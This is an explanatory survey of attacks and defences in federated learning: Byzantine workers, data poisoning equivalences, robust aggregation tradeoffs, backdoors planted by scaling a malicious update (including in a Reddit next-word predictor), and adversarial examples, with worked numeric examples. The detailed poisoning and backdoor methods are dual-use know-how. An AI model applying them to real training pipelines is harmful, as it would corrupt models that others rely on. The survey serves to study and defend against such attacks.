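Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues report in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* that robust methods with optimal guarantees have often succeeded in experiments because they clip gradients before aggregation. A fixed clipping threshold helps against some attacks but is ineffective or even harmful against others. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) presents a method that lets the server choose among several defences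 during training. The method stayed robust against existing attacks even when a large share of the updates was poisoned. The paper also introduces Trapsetter, an attack that lowers accuracy by up to another 10% compared with earlier attacks, and warns against regarding current defences as secure.

The better defences in these works limit the damage from crafted updates, but none prevents it in all cases. The remaining damage depends largely on how many workers the attacker controls.

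### How many clients could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research on untargeted attacks assumes far too many compromised clients, typically 20% to 50%. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. They consider at most 0.01% realistic for attackers who manipulate updates, and at most 0.1% for those who can only change the training data. They base these limits on surveys and discussions with specialists rather than counts of compromised phones, and two of the four authors work at Google.

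Their main argument is cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break their security, rent a network of hijacked phones, or build one through a popular app. At that price, buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and buying 25% would cost $6.25 billion. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep the attack code compatible with an app that changes often. Someone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might control 10% or more of the phones, but would probably also control the server, and no aggregation rule can protect against that.

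Shejwalkar and colleagues found that even plain averaging mostly withstood attacks when the share of compromised clients was realistic, because the server picks only a few clients per round. If it picks 50 and 0.01% of all clients are compromised, only one round in 200 includes a compromised client. If it picks 5,000, the upper end of what operators use, about 39% of rounds include at least one.

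Their results for averaging are weaker than their summary suggests. Manipulated updates from 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4% on a dataset of purchases. For FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, the introduction reports a loss of ten percentage points, but the results section reports only about two. Elsewhere they call a drop of three to seven points significant for a commercial system. They also score each run by the model's best accuracy in any round, so a run that an attack destroys halfway keeps its earlier score.

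Their case for simple defences is stronger. In norm-bounding, the server clips every update to a maximum length and then averages. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even with 1% of clients compromised. Norm-bounding wouldn't be enough if a large minority were compromised. In the seven-worker example, with a limit of 1.35, the two values of −100 become −1.35 and the average is 0.33. But if one client in 10,000 misbehaves, limiting the size of its update is usually sufficient.

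Fang and colleagues argued that an attacker could easily control a large share of the devices by registering many fake ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that an operator who lets in millions of fake accounts should fix that before using federated learning. This is reasonable advice for a company that can verify phones, but it doesn't help a project that lets anyone join.

In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) allow for up to 5% of clients with poisoned data and 1% with manipulated updates, which are 50 and 100 times the earlier estimates of a practical share. They trained detectors for spam text messages and malicious Android apps, and assumed that the attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule. Poisoned data reduced accuracy by at most 0.14% and manipulated updates by at most 1.52%. With a trimmed mean, the loss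 from manipulated updates on the spam task fell to 0.09%. These results support the conclusion that modest defences are enough, even at the higher shares, at least for these two tasks.

The cost argument applies only to attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely among hospitals or banks, which sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, but a contract doesn't prevent bugs. If one of ten hospitals runs a faulty program, 10% of the participants are faulty without an attacker having paid for anything. A faulty new version of a phone app could affect every client at once.

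### The cost when nobody misbehaves

If misbehaviour is rare, what a robust rule costs in ordinary rounds matters more. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients that held different kinds of data and no attackers:

| Rule | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| Average, trimmed mean, norm-bounding | 86.6% |
| MultiKrum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
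| Krum | 46.9% |

*On the Tension Between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves that some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. When no worker misbehaves, the worst-case error of a robust rule increases with the number of misbehaving workers it can tolerate. The paper also proves tight limits on how fast training can converge with such rules, and these show the same tradeoff.

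A small example shows why. Suppose five workers send 0, two send 1, and the server wants to tolerate two misbehaving workers. The two that sent 1 might be attackers, in which case the honest workers agree perfectly, and a rule with a finite robustness coefficient has to return 0. The rule still returns 0 if all seven are honest, although the correct average is then 2/7, or about 0.29. A rule that tolerates three misbehaving workers has to return 0 even when four honest workers send 0 and three send 1, and its error rises to 3/7.

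This is a worst case, which explains how the trimmed mean could match the average on CIFAR-10. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, 2025) describes the same problem for an operator who has to guess f. A higher guess protects against more misbehaving clients but can worsen performance when fewer are present.

When honest workers draw from the same data, larger samples reduce the slowdown caused by robust aggregation because they bring the honest gradients closer together. El Mhamdi and colleagues ran Bulyan with 39 honest workers and set it to tolerate nine attackers. Bulyan learned more slowly than averaging when each gradient came from only a few images, but the difference became small at about 24 images per gradient on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10.

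## Data poisoning compared with Byzantine behaviour: results from 2022 to 2026

Shejwalkar and colleagues thought an attacker could realistically reach more clients by corrupting their training data than by manipulating their updates. Corrupting data is easier because the attacker doesn't have to break into the training program. He can post fake reviews or mislabel photographs, and the client's own software turns them into harmful updates. If data poisoning is the main danger, an operator might not need a defence against arbitrary updates. Several papers since 2022 have compared the two threats mathematically, and they seem at first to disagree.

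### What each kind of worker can send

In round t, an honest worker i sends the gradient of its average loss R on its own dataset Dᵢ, at the current parameters x(t):

gᵢ(t) = ∇R(x(t); Dᵢ).

In the threat models that Boudou and colleagues compare, a poisoned worker uses the same formula as an honest worker, but with a corrupted dataset. The attacker prepares this dataset before training starts and knows the distributions from which the honest workers draw their data. A Byzantine worker can send any vector. It sees everything that the honest workers and the server exchange, can collude with other Byzantine workers, and can change its behaviour in any round.

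A Byzantine worker can carry out any data poisoning attack by computing the gradient of corrupted data and sending it. It is therefore at least as dangerous as a poisoned worker, but it is an open question how much more damage it can do by sending arbitrary messages instead.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter x, its estimate of some quantity, and the loss for a measurement y is ½(x − y)². The gradient is x − y. A worker with the false measurement y = 5 sends −4 when x is 1, −2 when x is 3, and 0 when x reaches 5, so its pull weakens as the model approaches the false value. A Byzantine worker can send −4 at every step, or switch to +4 halfway through training.

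Although the term "data poisoning" implies intent, the formula also covers accidental errors. A hospital whose scanner software mislabels images by accident sends the same gradients as one where an intruder changed the labels in the same way.

### Turning false gradients into false data

In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) argued that in one family of systems, an attacker who only supplies data can steer the model as far as one who sends false gradients. They were replying to critics of the Byzantine model, who objected that most workers are trustworthy machines that run the prescribed program.

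The systems they studied use personalised federated learning, in which each user n has a model of his own, θₙ, in addition to a shared model x. In the simplest version, training minimises

Σ Lₙ(θₙ) + λ Σ ‖x − θₙ‖²,

where Lₙ measures how badly user n's model fits his data. The second sum keeps the users' models close to the shared one, and λ sets how strongly. In each round, a user updates his own model and sends the server the gradient of his part of the second sum, 2λ(x − θₙ).

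Suppose an attacker has found a series of false gradients that settles down to some value g and brings the shared model to his target, x*. He can reach the same target with data alone, in two steps:

1. He works out a false personal model, θ* = x* − g/(2λ). When the shared model is at x*, an honest user with this personal model would send exactly g.
2. He generates many random inputs and labels them with the answers that θ* would give. He then follows the training procedure honestly, and with enough examples his personal model ends up close to θ*.

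Suppose four honest users have so much data that their models stay at 2, λ is 1, and the attacker wants the shared model to be 10. At x = 10, each honest user sends 2 × (10 − 2) = 16. The attacker has to cancel a total of 64, so g = −64 and θ* = 10 + 32 = 42. The attacker fabricates measurements that fit a value of 42, and the shared model becomes the average of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 42, which is 10. One Byzantine worker can control a plain average with the same calculation, but here the attacker never sends a false gradient.

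The proof requires each user's loss to be convex (its graph never curves downwards), the step size to be constant, and the attacker's gradients to converge. The system must also have a property that Farhadkhani and colleagues call local PAC* learning, which means that any user who supplies enough honest data gets a personal model as close as he likes to the one he prefers, whatever the other users do. They prove that linear and logistic regression have this property. It is desirable because users who can't get a good model have little reason to take part, but it also lets an attacker give himself any personal model he wants.

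Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with ten honest users, each with 6,000 handwritten digits. The attacker wanted the shared model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with 9 read as 0. In each round, the attacker estimated the other users' gradients from the last change in the shared model, then sent the gradient that would bring the model closest to the target. After this worked with false gradients, the researchers converted the attack into data poisoning. Adding 2,000 fabricated images to the 60,000 honest ones was enough to make the model mislabel the digits as intended. The attacker placed the fabricated images close to the boundary between the labels, where each example gives the most information about the model, and some had pixel values outside the valid range. A version with valid pixel values also worked, but required many more images.

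For linear regression, one fabricated example is enough for the attack. However, the example's input has to grow in proportion to the number of users, N, and its answer in proportion to N², so a simple check for outliers could find it. The attacker can instead supply on the order of N² examples of normal size. This is practical against ten users, but a billion users would require around 10¹⁸ examples.

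The equivalence therefore counters only part of Shejwalkar and colleagues' argument. It shows that attackers can produce the effect of false gradients without access to the training program, but Shejwalkar and colleagues' main argument against large attacks was the cost of controlling enough clients. Farhadkhani and colleagues are considering social media, where fake accounts are cheap. They cite Facebook's report that it removed around 6 billion of them in 2019.

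Two equivalent attacks can also both fail. When Farhadkhani and colleagues replaced the squared distance in the second sum with the plain distance, λ‖x − θₙ‖, the attack on MNIST failed. The gradient of this term is never longer than λ, however extreme the user's personal model is, so a single attacker can't outweigh ten honest users who pull in the same direction. The theorem also covers this version, in which false gradients and false data are equally weak.

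Neural networks don't satisfy the conditions of the proof. Swapping two neurons changes the list of parameters but not what the network computes, so a user has no single preferred list for training to recover. The theory does apply if training adjusts only the last layer, and Farhadkhani and colleagues successfully attacked a model trained this way on CIFAR-10. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) extends the idea to full networks by searching for inputs whose gradient is closest to a chosen malicious one. Inputs that have to look legitimate can't produce some malicious gradients, but the approximations were still good enough to spoil the training of recent image classifiers, even with a state-of-the-art defence against false gradients.

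### Equal damage to optimisation

Because of the equivalence, limits on what any algorithm can achieve against Byzantine workers also apply to poisoned data. For example, suppose an algorithm guarantees that the shared model's distance from the honest users' average is at most C times the largest disagreement between two honest users. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that C must be at least f/(n − f).

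The earlier example with seven workers, five at 0 and two at 1, shows why. All seven send true gradients of the data they hold. An algorithm that tolerates two misbehaving workers has to return 0, in case the two at 1 are poisoned. If two of the five at 0 are poisoned instead, the honest average is 2/5 = 0.4. The algorithm is then off by 0.4, which is f/(n − f) times the honest workers' disagreement.

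This suggests that a Byzantine worker's extra freedom adds little to the damage it can do against a good robust aggregation rule. Such a rule already limits the effect of enormous vectors. The most damaging remaining attack is often to imitate an honest worker with unusual data, which a worker with poisoned data can also do.

In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, first released in 2024, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) prove that solutions designed for Byzantine workers are, in a precise sense, optimal even when the attacker can only poison data. Their theorem concerns optimisation error, which is the amount by which the final model's loss on the honest workers' data exceeds the lowest possible loss.

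Poisoned data alone cause some minimum error under every algorithm, and a good robust rule keeps the error from Byzantine workers to the same order of magnitude. Since Byzantine workers can do everything that poisoned ones can, the worst-case errors under the two threats are then of the same order. Assuming only data poisoning therefore improves the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. According to Boudou and colleagues, a rule keeps the error this low if its robustness coefficient κ is on the order of f/n, a condition that Krum on its own does not meet.

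The paper also studies a more general kind of poisoning, which Boudou and colleagues call the locally poisonous setting. Some workers have fully poisonous data, which the attacker can corrupt entirely. The others have partially poisonous data, and the attacker can corrupt only a fraction of it. Suppose 100 workers hold 1,000 examples each. An attacker could corrupt all the data of ten workers, or 100 examples on every worker. Both attacks corrupt 10,000 examples, but the second affects every worker. Counting each affected worker as misbehaving would give f = 100, so no guarantee for f < n/2 would apply, even though 90% of every dataset is sound.

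Partial poisoning probably better describes data collected from the web, where a few manipulated pages can end up in everyone's dataset. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that Byzantine-robust schemes give optimal solutions against both partial and full poisoning, and that full poisoning does more harm than partial poisoning when honest workers hold different kinds of data. A likely reason is that a fully poisoned worker can imitate an honest worker with very unusual data, as in the example with seven workers. If only 10% of a worker's examples are false, the other 90% still pull its gradient towards the right value.

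### A gap on unseen data

A model's generalisation error is the difference between its average loss on new data and its average loss on the training data. Boudou and colleagues proved in 2026 that Byzantine workers can make this error larger than any poisoning attack can.

The proof uses uniform stability. Training is ε-uniformly stable if changing any one example in the honest workers' data changes the trained model's expected loss on any test example by at most ε. The generalisation error is then also at most ε in expectation. This makes sense because a model that has memorised a training example would do worse on that example if it had been missing from the training data.

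They analyse a rule called SMEA (smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging), which averages the n − f gradients that agree best with one another. If the model has one parameter, these are the n − f values with the lowest variance. Suppose that each worker has m examples, that training runs for T rounds with step size γ, and that no example's gradient is longer than C. For convex losses and poisoned data, they show that

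ε ≤ 2γC²T · [ f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m) ],

and that no better bound is possible, apart from constant factors. The second term in the brackets is the ordinary effect of one example among the (n − f)m that the honest workers hold, and it shrinks as they collect more data. The first term comes from the poisoning and doesn't shrink.

The proof shows why with three workers, one of them poisoned, and a model whose gradient on an example z is just z. The first worker has 100 examples equal to 0, the second has only examples equal to −1, and the attacker gives the third only examples equal to 0.99. SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, and gets 0.495. Changing one of the first worker's examples from 0 to −1 makes its gradient −0.01, which is slightly closer to −1 than to 0.99. SMEA then averages −0.01 and −1 and gets −0.505, so changing one example in a hundred reverses the direction of training.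 With a million examples per worker, the attacker could set up an even closer tie.

For Byzantine workers, the term f/(n − f) grows to at least the order of

√(f/(n − 2f)),

but Boudou and colleagues prove this only when at least a third of the workers are Byzantine (f ≥ n/3). For 15 workers, the two rates are:

| f | Poisoning: f/(n − f) | Byzantine: √(f/(n − 2f)) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
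| 6 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 3.0 |

The ratio is (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). It is 2 for any n when a third of the workers misbehave, and it rises as f approaches n/2. With 50 Byzantine workers out of 101, it is about 7. These figures omit constant factors, so they describe the gap's growth better than its size.

### What the extra freedom buys

An attack based on their proof can be illustrated with 15 workers and f = 5. Each worker has one example between −1 and 1, and the gradient is again the example. Of the ten honest workers, five send 1 and five send −1. The honest average is 0, so without an attack the parameter would stay at its starting value, 0.

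The five Byzantine workers all send 2.9. The ten honest values have a variance of 1, but the five values of 2.9 and the five honest values of 1 together have a variance of about 0.9. SMEA therefore selects that group, drops the honest workers that sent −1, and returns 1.95. After five rounds with a step size of 1, the parameter is at −9.75.

Now suppose one honest worker's example is 0 instead of 1. The Byzantine workers notice the difference in the messages and send a very large number instead of 2.9. SMEA rejects it and averages the ten honest gradients. The average is −0.1, so the parameter is +0.5 after five rounds. Changing one example has moved the final parameter by 10.25. With poisoned workers, the formula above gives a change of at most 2 × 5 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 6, and if the server averaged only the honest workers, the change would be 0.5.

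The Byzantine workers have two advantages here. First, they can send 2.9, whereas a poisoned worker's data and gradients have to lie between −1 and 1. More generally, a poisoned gradient is still the gradient of a well-behaved loss function, so its length is limited and it changes only gradually as the parameters change. Second, Byzantine workers can react to what they observe during training, while a data-poisoning attacker has to choose the data before training starts.

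When the cost function is only convex, the bounds on the damage grow with the number of rounds. When it is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the bounds stay below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. The proof that a gap exists covers convex costs, but the cost functions of neural networks generally aren't convex.

Stability only guarantees that the generalisation error stays below ε, so Boudou and colleagues construct a problem in which the error equals ε/(4(n − f)) under either threat. The gap in stability between the two threats then carries over to generalisation. They simulated this problem with 15 workers, one example per worker and five rounds, and varied f from 1 to 7. The error under the worst-case poisoning attack closely matched the theoretical maximum, which is about 0.03 for f = 1, 0.15 for f = 5 and 0.31 for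 f = 7. They tuned the Byzantine attack numerically to keep its values just inside the range that SMEA accepts, and it caused a larger error than poisoning for every f.

For f below 5, where less than a third of the workers misbehave, the simulation is the main evidence of a gap. Boudou and colleagues have no strong lower bound there, so nobody knows whether Byzantine workers are worse only by a constant factor or by an order of magnitude. Their upper bound for Byzantine workers is on the order of √(f/(n − f)), which is much larger than the corresponding expression for poisoning when few workers misbehave. With one misbehaving worker in 100, it is about 0.10, compared with 0.01 for poisoning. With one in 1,000, it is about 0.03, compared with 0.001.

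The gap has been proven for attackers who control between a third and a half of all workers, far more than Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic when the workers are phones. At the shares they considered realistic, the theory allows a large gap but doesn't prove there is one.

### Why the results don't contradict one another

The 2022 equivalence concerns where an attacker can steer the shared model, given the honest users' data. For any such data, he can find a poisoned dataset that works about as well as a converging gradient attack. He can tailor this dataset to the exact honest data and include examples of any size. The 2026 paper removes both options by keeping the poisoned data the same when an honest example changes and limiting how large any example's gradient can be. Under these restrictions, fabricated data cannot replace every false gradient.

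Boudou and colleagues add that the 2022 analysis covers training with ordinary averaging, which offers no protection against a Byzantine worker. Two attacks that are equivalent against an undefended server can still differ in how much they achieve against a robust rule.

The 2024 result covers robust rules, but only for the loss on the training data. That loss depends on how accurately the server estimates the right direction in each round, and in the worst case poisoning and Byzantine attacks make this estimate about equally inaccurate. Stability depends on how much the final model changes when one honest example is changed. A Byzantine attack can increase this change without making the estimated direction any less accurate than poisoning already does.

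Unlike the 2026 paper, the 2024 paper also found that the two threats have comparable effects on unseen data, but the two papers study different settings. In the 2024 paper, honest workers draw fresh examples in every round, whereas in the 2026 paper each worker reuses a dataset that it collected beforehand. With fresh examples, there is no fixed training set to memorise, and replacing one example changes only one round's gradient. Older proofs of comparable error rates, including the one in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, assume that all honest workers draw from the same distribution, while the attack above relies on honest workers that disagree as much as possible.

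Boudou and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Allouah, Karimireddy, Fang and their colleagues in which crafted updates reduced test accuracy more than simple poisoning, such as flipping labels, did. One explanation was that researchers had worked harder on the crafted updates and used weak poisoning attacks. The new proof shows that weak attacks can't be the whole explanation in general, because a gap remains when both attacks are the best possible. It doesn't determine how much of the difference in any particular experiment comes from this remaining gap.

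### Poisoned labels and the plain average

Robust rules have a disadvantage under poisoning that they don't have against Byzantine workers, because limits on the data can make plain averaging safe enough. This is easiest to see if the attacker can change only the labels. Suppose seven workers estimate the share of examples with the label 1, and every label is either 0 or 1. Three honest workers have only examples labelled 0 and two have only examples labelled 1, so the correct answer is 0.4. The attacker relabels all the data of the other two workers. With the squared loss from before, training under each rule ends at these values:

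| Rule | Attacker uses the label 0 | Attacker uses the label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Median | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The average is closest to 0.4 in both cases. A false label can differ from the correct average by at most 1, so two poisoned workers out of seven can't move the average by more than 2/7, or about 0.29. The trimmed mean and the median also limit the attackers, but they discard honest workers' values too. The honest workers disagree so much here that discarding their values does more harm than the attack.

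If all five honest workers had the same mix of labels, with 40% labelled 1, the median and the trimmed mean would both return 0.4. The average would still be 0.29 or 0.57. Averaging therefore does better than the other two rules only if the honest workers' data differ enough.

Averaging is also less sensitive than SMEA to changes in single training examples. Boudou and colleagues describe SMEA as unavoidably less stable than simple averaging under poisoning. In the case with three workers, changing one example in a hundred moved SMEA's output by 1, but it moves the plain average by only about 0.003. They trace the problem to the loss of co-coercivity, a property that keeps ordinary gradient steps from driving two nearby models apart. They know of no robust rule that preserves it, and whether one exists is an open question.

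Averaging loses its advantage if the attacker can also choose the inputs freely. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that, in linear regression, one fabricated example with a large enough input and answer can then move the shared model anywhere.

### Proving that a gradient comes from fixed data

A server could try to take away the extra freedom of Byzantine workers. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In training, it could work as follows:

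1. Before the first round, each worker sends the server a commitment to its dataset. This is a short string that reveals nothing about the data but fixes them, rather like a sealed envelope.
2. The worker proves that every example in the dataset lies within an allowed range.
3. In each round, it sends its gradient with a proof that it computed this gradient from the committed data and the current parameters.
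4. The server ignores any gradient without a valid proof.

A worker that passes these checks can do no more than poison its data. The range limits its gradients, and the commitment prevents it from changing its data in response to what it sees. In the example with 15 workers, the five attackers could no longer send 2.9 or switch to an enormous number, and the effect of changing one honest example would fall from 10.25 to at most 6. If workers use a random sample of their data in each round, the proof must also cover how the sample is chosen. Otherwise an attacker could hold a varied dataset and pick whichever examples suit the attack in that round.

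The checks don't depend on the cause of a wrong gradient, so they should also expose a faulty chip whose result doesn't match the committed data. A worker can still refuse to send anything, which makes it equivalent to a crashed worker. All workers, including honest ones, must also do extra computation in every round to produce the proofs.

Zero-knowledge proofs can't establish that the data are true. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" would pass any reasonable range check, and a worker can correctly compute a gradient from it. Farhadkhani and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a poisoner can hand over his whole dataset and prove that he followed the procedure exactly. Where there is no agreed right answer, as in deciding which posts count as hate speech, he can also claim that the data reflect his honest opinion. Rejecting such data as outliers may silence people who really hold a minority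 view.

Boudou and colleagues therefore recommend combining such proofs with a robust learning algorithm. The proofs also don't limit the number of attackers, because someone who registers a thousand fake accounts can commit to a thousand false datasets and prove every gradient correct.

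## Backdoors and adversarial examples: where the categories overlap

Most of the attacks described so far lower a model's overall accuracy, which an operator can notice by testing it. A backdoored model passes such tests because it errs only on inputs with a feature the attacker has chosen, called the trigger. On those inputs, it usually gives the answer the attacker wants.

### Replacing the model in a single round

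*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed how a single client can plant a backdoor. The attacker fully controls one or a few clients, such as phones infected with malware. The attacker can choose the data, change the training program and edit the update, but has no influence over the server or the honest clients.

In one experiment, 100 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the attacker wanted it to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. CIFAR-10 contains only 12 to 30 images of each kind. The researchers gave the attacker all but three of each kind and tested the backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the remaining three, so the test was narrow. In another experiment, they trained a next-word predictor, like the ones in phone keyboards, on the posts of 83,293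 Reddit users. The attacker wanted it to complete phrases such as "pasta from Astoria is" with a chosen word. Neither backdoor requires anyone to tamper with an input later, because ordinary inputs trigger it. For example, any user who types the phrase gets the attacker's word.

The attacker trains his copy of the model on ordinary and backdoor examples until it handles both. If he submitted this copy unchanged, averaging would cancel out most of the backdoor, so he enlarges the change first. Let G be the current shared model and X the backdoored one. In both experiments the server multiplied each client's change by about 1/100 before adding it to G, so the attacker sent

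100 · (X − G).

Suppose the model has one parameter, the current shared model G is 2, and the attacker's target model X is 2.1. The attacker sends a change of 10, and the server adds 10/100 = 0.1 to G and gets 2.1. Near the end of training, the honest clients' changes almost cancel out, so the new shared model is almost exactly X.

One such update raised accuracy on the backdoor task to nearly 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task. The backdoor faded as honest clients continued training, but even a weak one lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted late in training lasted much longer than early ones, because honest updates are smaller by then and overwrite less of the backdoor.

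An attacker with several clients gets more chances to take part in training. In the Reddit experiment, eight clients out of about 80,000 were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. An attacker who only poisoned data needed at least 50 times as many. The paper's introduction gives the number as 400, while its results section gives it as 2.5% of all clients, or about 2,000.

The server can't spot the enlarged update if it uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates. For servers that do inspect single updates, the attacker trains his model to minimise

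α · (loss on ordinary and backdoor examples) + (1 − α) · (anomaly score),

where the anomaly score is whatever the server's detector measures, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The result contains the backdoor and still resembles an honest model.

### Permitted by the model, missed by the guarantee

Bagdasaryan and colleagues distinguish backdoors from Byzantine attacks, which they treat as attempts to stop a model from converging. That view of Byzantine attacks is too narrow for the threat model of Blanchard and colleagues, in which a Byzantine worker can send any vector, including the backdoor update 100 · (X − G). But Bagdasaryan and colleagues are right that Byzantine-tolerant training aims at "convergence (but not integrity)".

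The usual guarantee concerns Q, the average loss of the honest workers. In *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (2022), an algorithm is (f, ε)-resilient if, despite f faulty machines, it finds parameters θ with

E‖∇Q(θ)‖² ≤ ε.

Allouah and colleagues use the same kind of definition for training with a server. It requires the average loss Q to have a small gradient at θ. Because Q is an average over the honest workers' data, inputs that are rare in those data hardly affect it.

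For example, suppose a model outputs a + b on inputs with the trigger and a on all others. The correct answer is always 2, the loss on an example is half the squared error, and one in 1,000 of the honest workers' examples has the trigger. The best parameters are a = 2 and b = 0. Now suppose an attacker has moved b to 10. The model is still right on ordinary inputs but outputs 12 on inputs with the trigger. The average loss is only 0.001 × ½ × 10² = 0.05. The gradient has two components, each equal to 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, so its squared length is 0.0002.

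An algorithm with ε = 0.0002 could therefore return this model. The same ε would limit an error in a, which affects every input, to about 0.014, so the guarantee is about 700 times stricter for a general error than for the backdoor. If no honest worker has any example with the trigger, b can take any value without affecting the average loss.

The attacker still has to get b to 10. If b mattered only for inputs with the trigger, the honest gradients for b would be almost identical, and the attacker could barely move the median. In a neural network, however, the parameters that process the trigger also process other inputs, so the honest gradients scatter. Suppose they scatter around zero as the five honest values in the Krum example scattered around 1.0. Two attackers who send values just below the lowest honest one can make Krum return about −0.3 in every round. With a step size of 0.1, b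 reaches 10 after about 340 rounds.

In *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) present a rule that keeps the result close to the honest average even for models with very many parameters. The rule withstood ten attacks, including backdoors, but they warn that some attack might barely bias each round and still reach a malicious goal over the whole of training.

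### Attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

A server that limits the length of updates can stop the enlarged update of 2018, so later attackers send smaller ones over many rounds. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, compared both approaches on CIFAR-10 with an attacker who controlled ten of 100 clients. Their results give the percentage of images with the trigger that the model classified as the attacker wanted:

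| Rule | Enlarged updates in one round, fixed trigger | Many rounds, fixed trigger | Many rounds, A3FL | Many rounds, IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.4 | 58.2 | 96.9 | 100 |
| Median | 49.8 | 59.5 | 98.9 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Norm-bounding | 0.0 | 48.9 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 | 31.9 | 100 |

The A3FL and IBA attacks optimise the trigger against the current model instead of using a fixed patch. The trimmed mean stopped enlarged updates but did worse than plain averaging against small ones. Krum was weak against enlarged updates because it favours updates with close neighbours, and these were close to one another. It did better against small updates sent over many rounds, when only about one attacker took part at a time. None of the aggregation rules stopped IBA.

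Some published attacks are weaker than they seem. Dao and colleagues found that the official A3FL code allowed pixel values that no real image can have, and that the attack became much less effective once they corrected this.

Their attacker doesn't know the aggregation rule, but the one in *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) knows it and sees every honest update before sending his own. With one to four of 20 clients, he broke all seven defences tested, while the models' accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed between 76% and 88%. He needed only one client to defeat Krum, which did well against fixed triggers over many rounds in the BackFed tests. That client blended its backdoored model with the honest average and searched for the most harmful mixture that Krum would still select.

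Fenaux and colleagues argue that robust rules and detectors stop updates that deviate strongly, while further training on clean data removes backdoors that deviate only slightly. Three of their combinations of the two kinds of defence held against eight attackers out of 20. But they count a defence as holding if fewer than half of the images with the trigger fool the model, and with one combination 35.5% still did. The server also needs clean data, in this case 2,000 images, or 4% of the training set. Dao and colleagues think this requirement goes against the purpose of federated learning. Fenaux and colleagues suggest getting the data from public sources or volunteers, which seems easier for photographs of cars than for private messages.

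### Attacking a finished model

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered so that a finished model misjudges it, such as a stop sign with slight changes that a car reads as a speed limit. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, use a standard method, projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how the loss depends on the input x, not on the parameters, and changes the input step by step to increase the loss:

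x(k+1) = Π( x(k) + α · sign(∇ₓ loss) ).

Here α is the step size, the sign function turns each positive entry into +1 and each negative entry into −1, and Π keeps the total change within a permitted size so that people don't notice it.

Many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds the results, and classifies the image as a stop sign if the total is positive. For one image, the total is 0.6. If an attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01, the total falls by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1, to −0.4, and the model no longer classifies the image as a stop sign.

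Adversarial examples are inputs altered to fool a trained model. They can work even if every worker sent correct gradients throughout training, so they aren't Byzantine attacks. Robust aggregation doesn't prevent them, because at best it produces the model that the honest workers would have trained on their own, and that model is vulnerable too. In one test by Kim and colleagues, a model trained in the ordinary way without attackers classified 85.3% of unaltered inputs correctly, but only 0.6% of altered ones.

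Bagdasaryan and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples by their effect on the boundaries between classes. Adversarial examples exploit the boundaries a model already has, while a backdoor shifts them. Suppose an attacker wants self-driving cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. With adversarial examples, he would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards, but a backdoor in the shared model would work without changing any of them.

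Bagdasaryan and colleagues call backdoors triggered by added pixels "strictly weaker" than adversarial examples, since the attacker has to interfere with both the training and the input. The IBA results suggest otherwise. IBA's optimised triggers began as adversarial examples, fooling the model on up to 60% of the CIFAR-10 test images before any poisoning, and poisoning raised their success to 100%.

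### Clients who exploit or weaken the shared model

Federated learning makes adversarial examples easier for clients to create, because every client receives a copy of the model. A client can compute the gradient exactly and craft inputs that fool the same model on other clients' devices, whereas an outsider may have to query the model many times or train a substitute. Kim and colleagues assume their attacker has this kind of access. The client may still follow every instruction during training, in which case it counts as honest in the Byzantine failure model and the server has nothing to detect.

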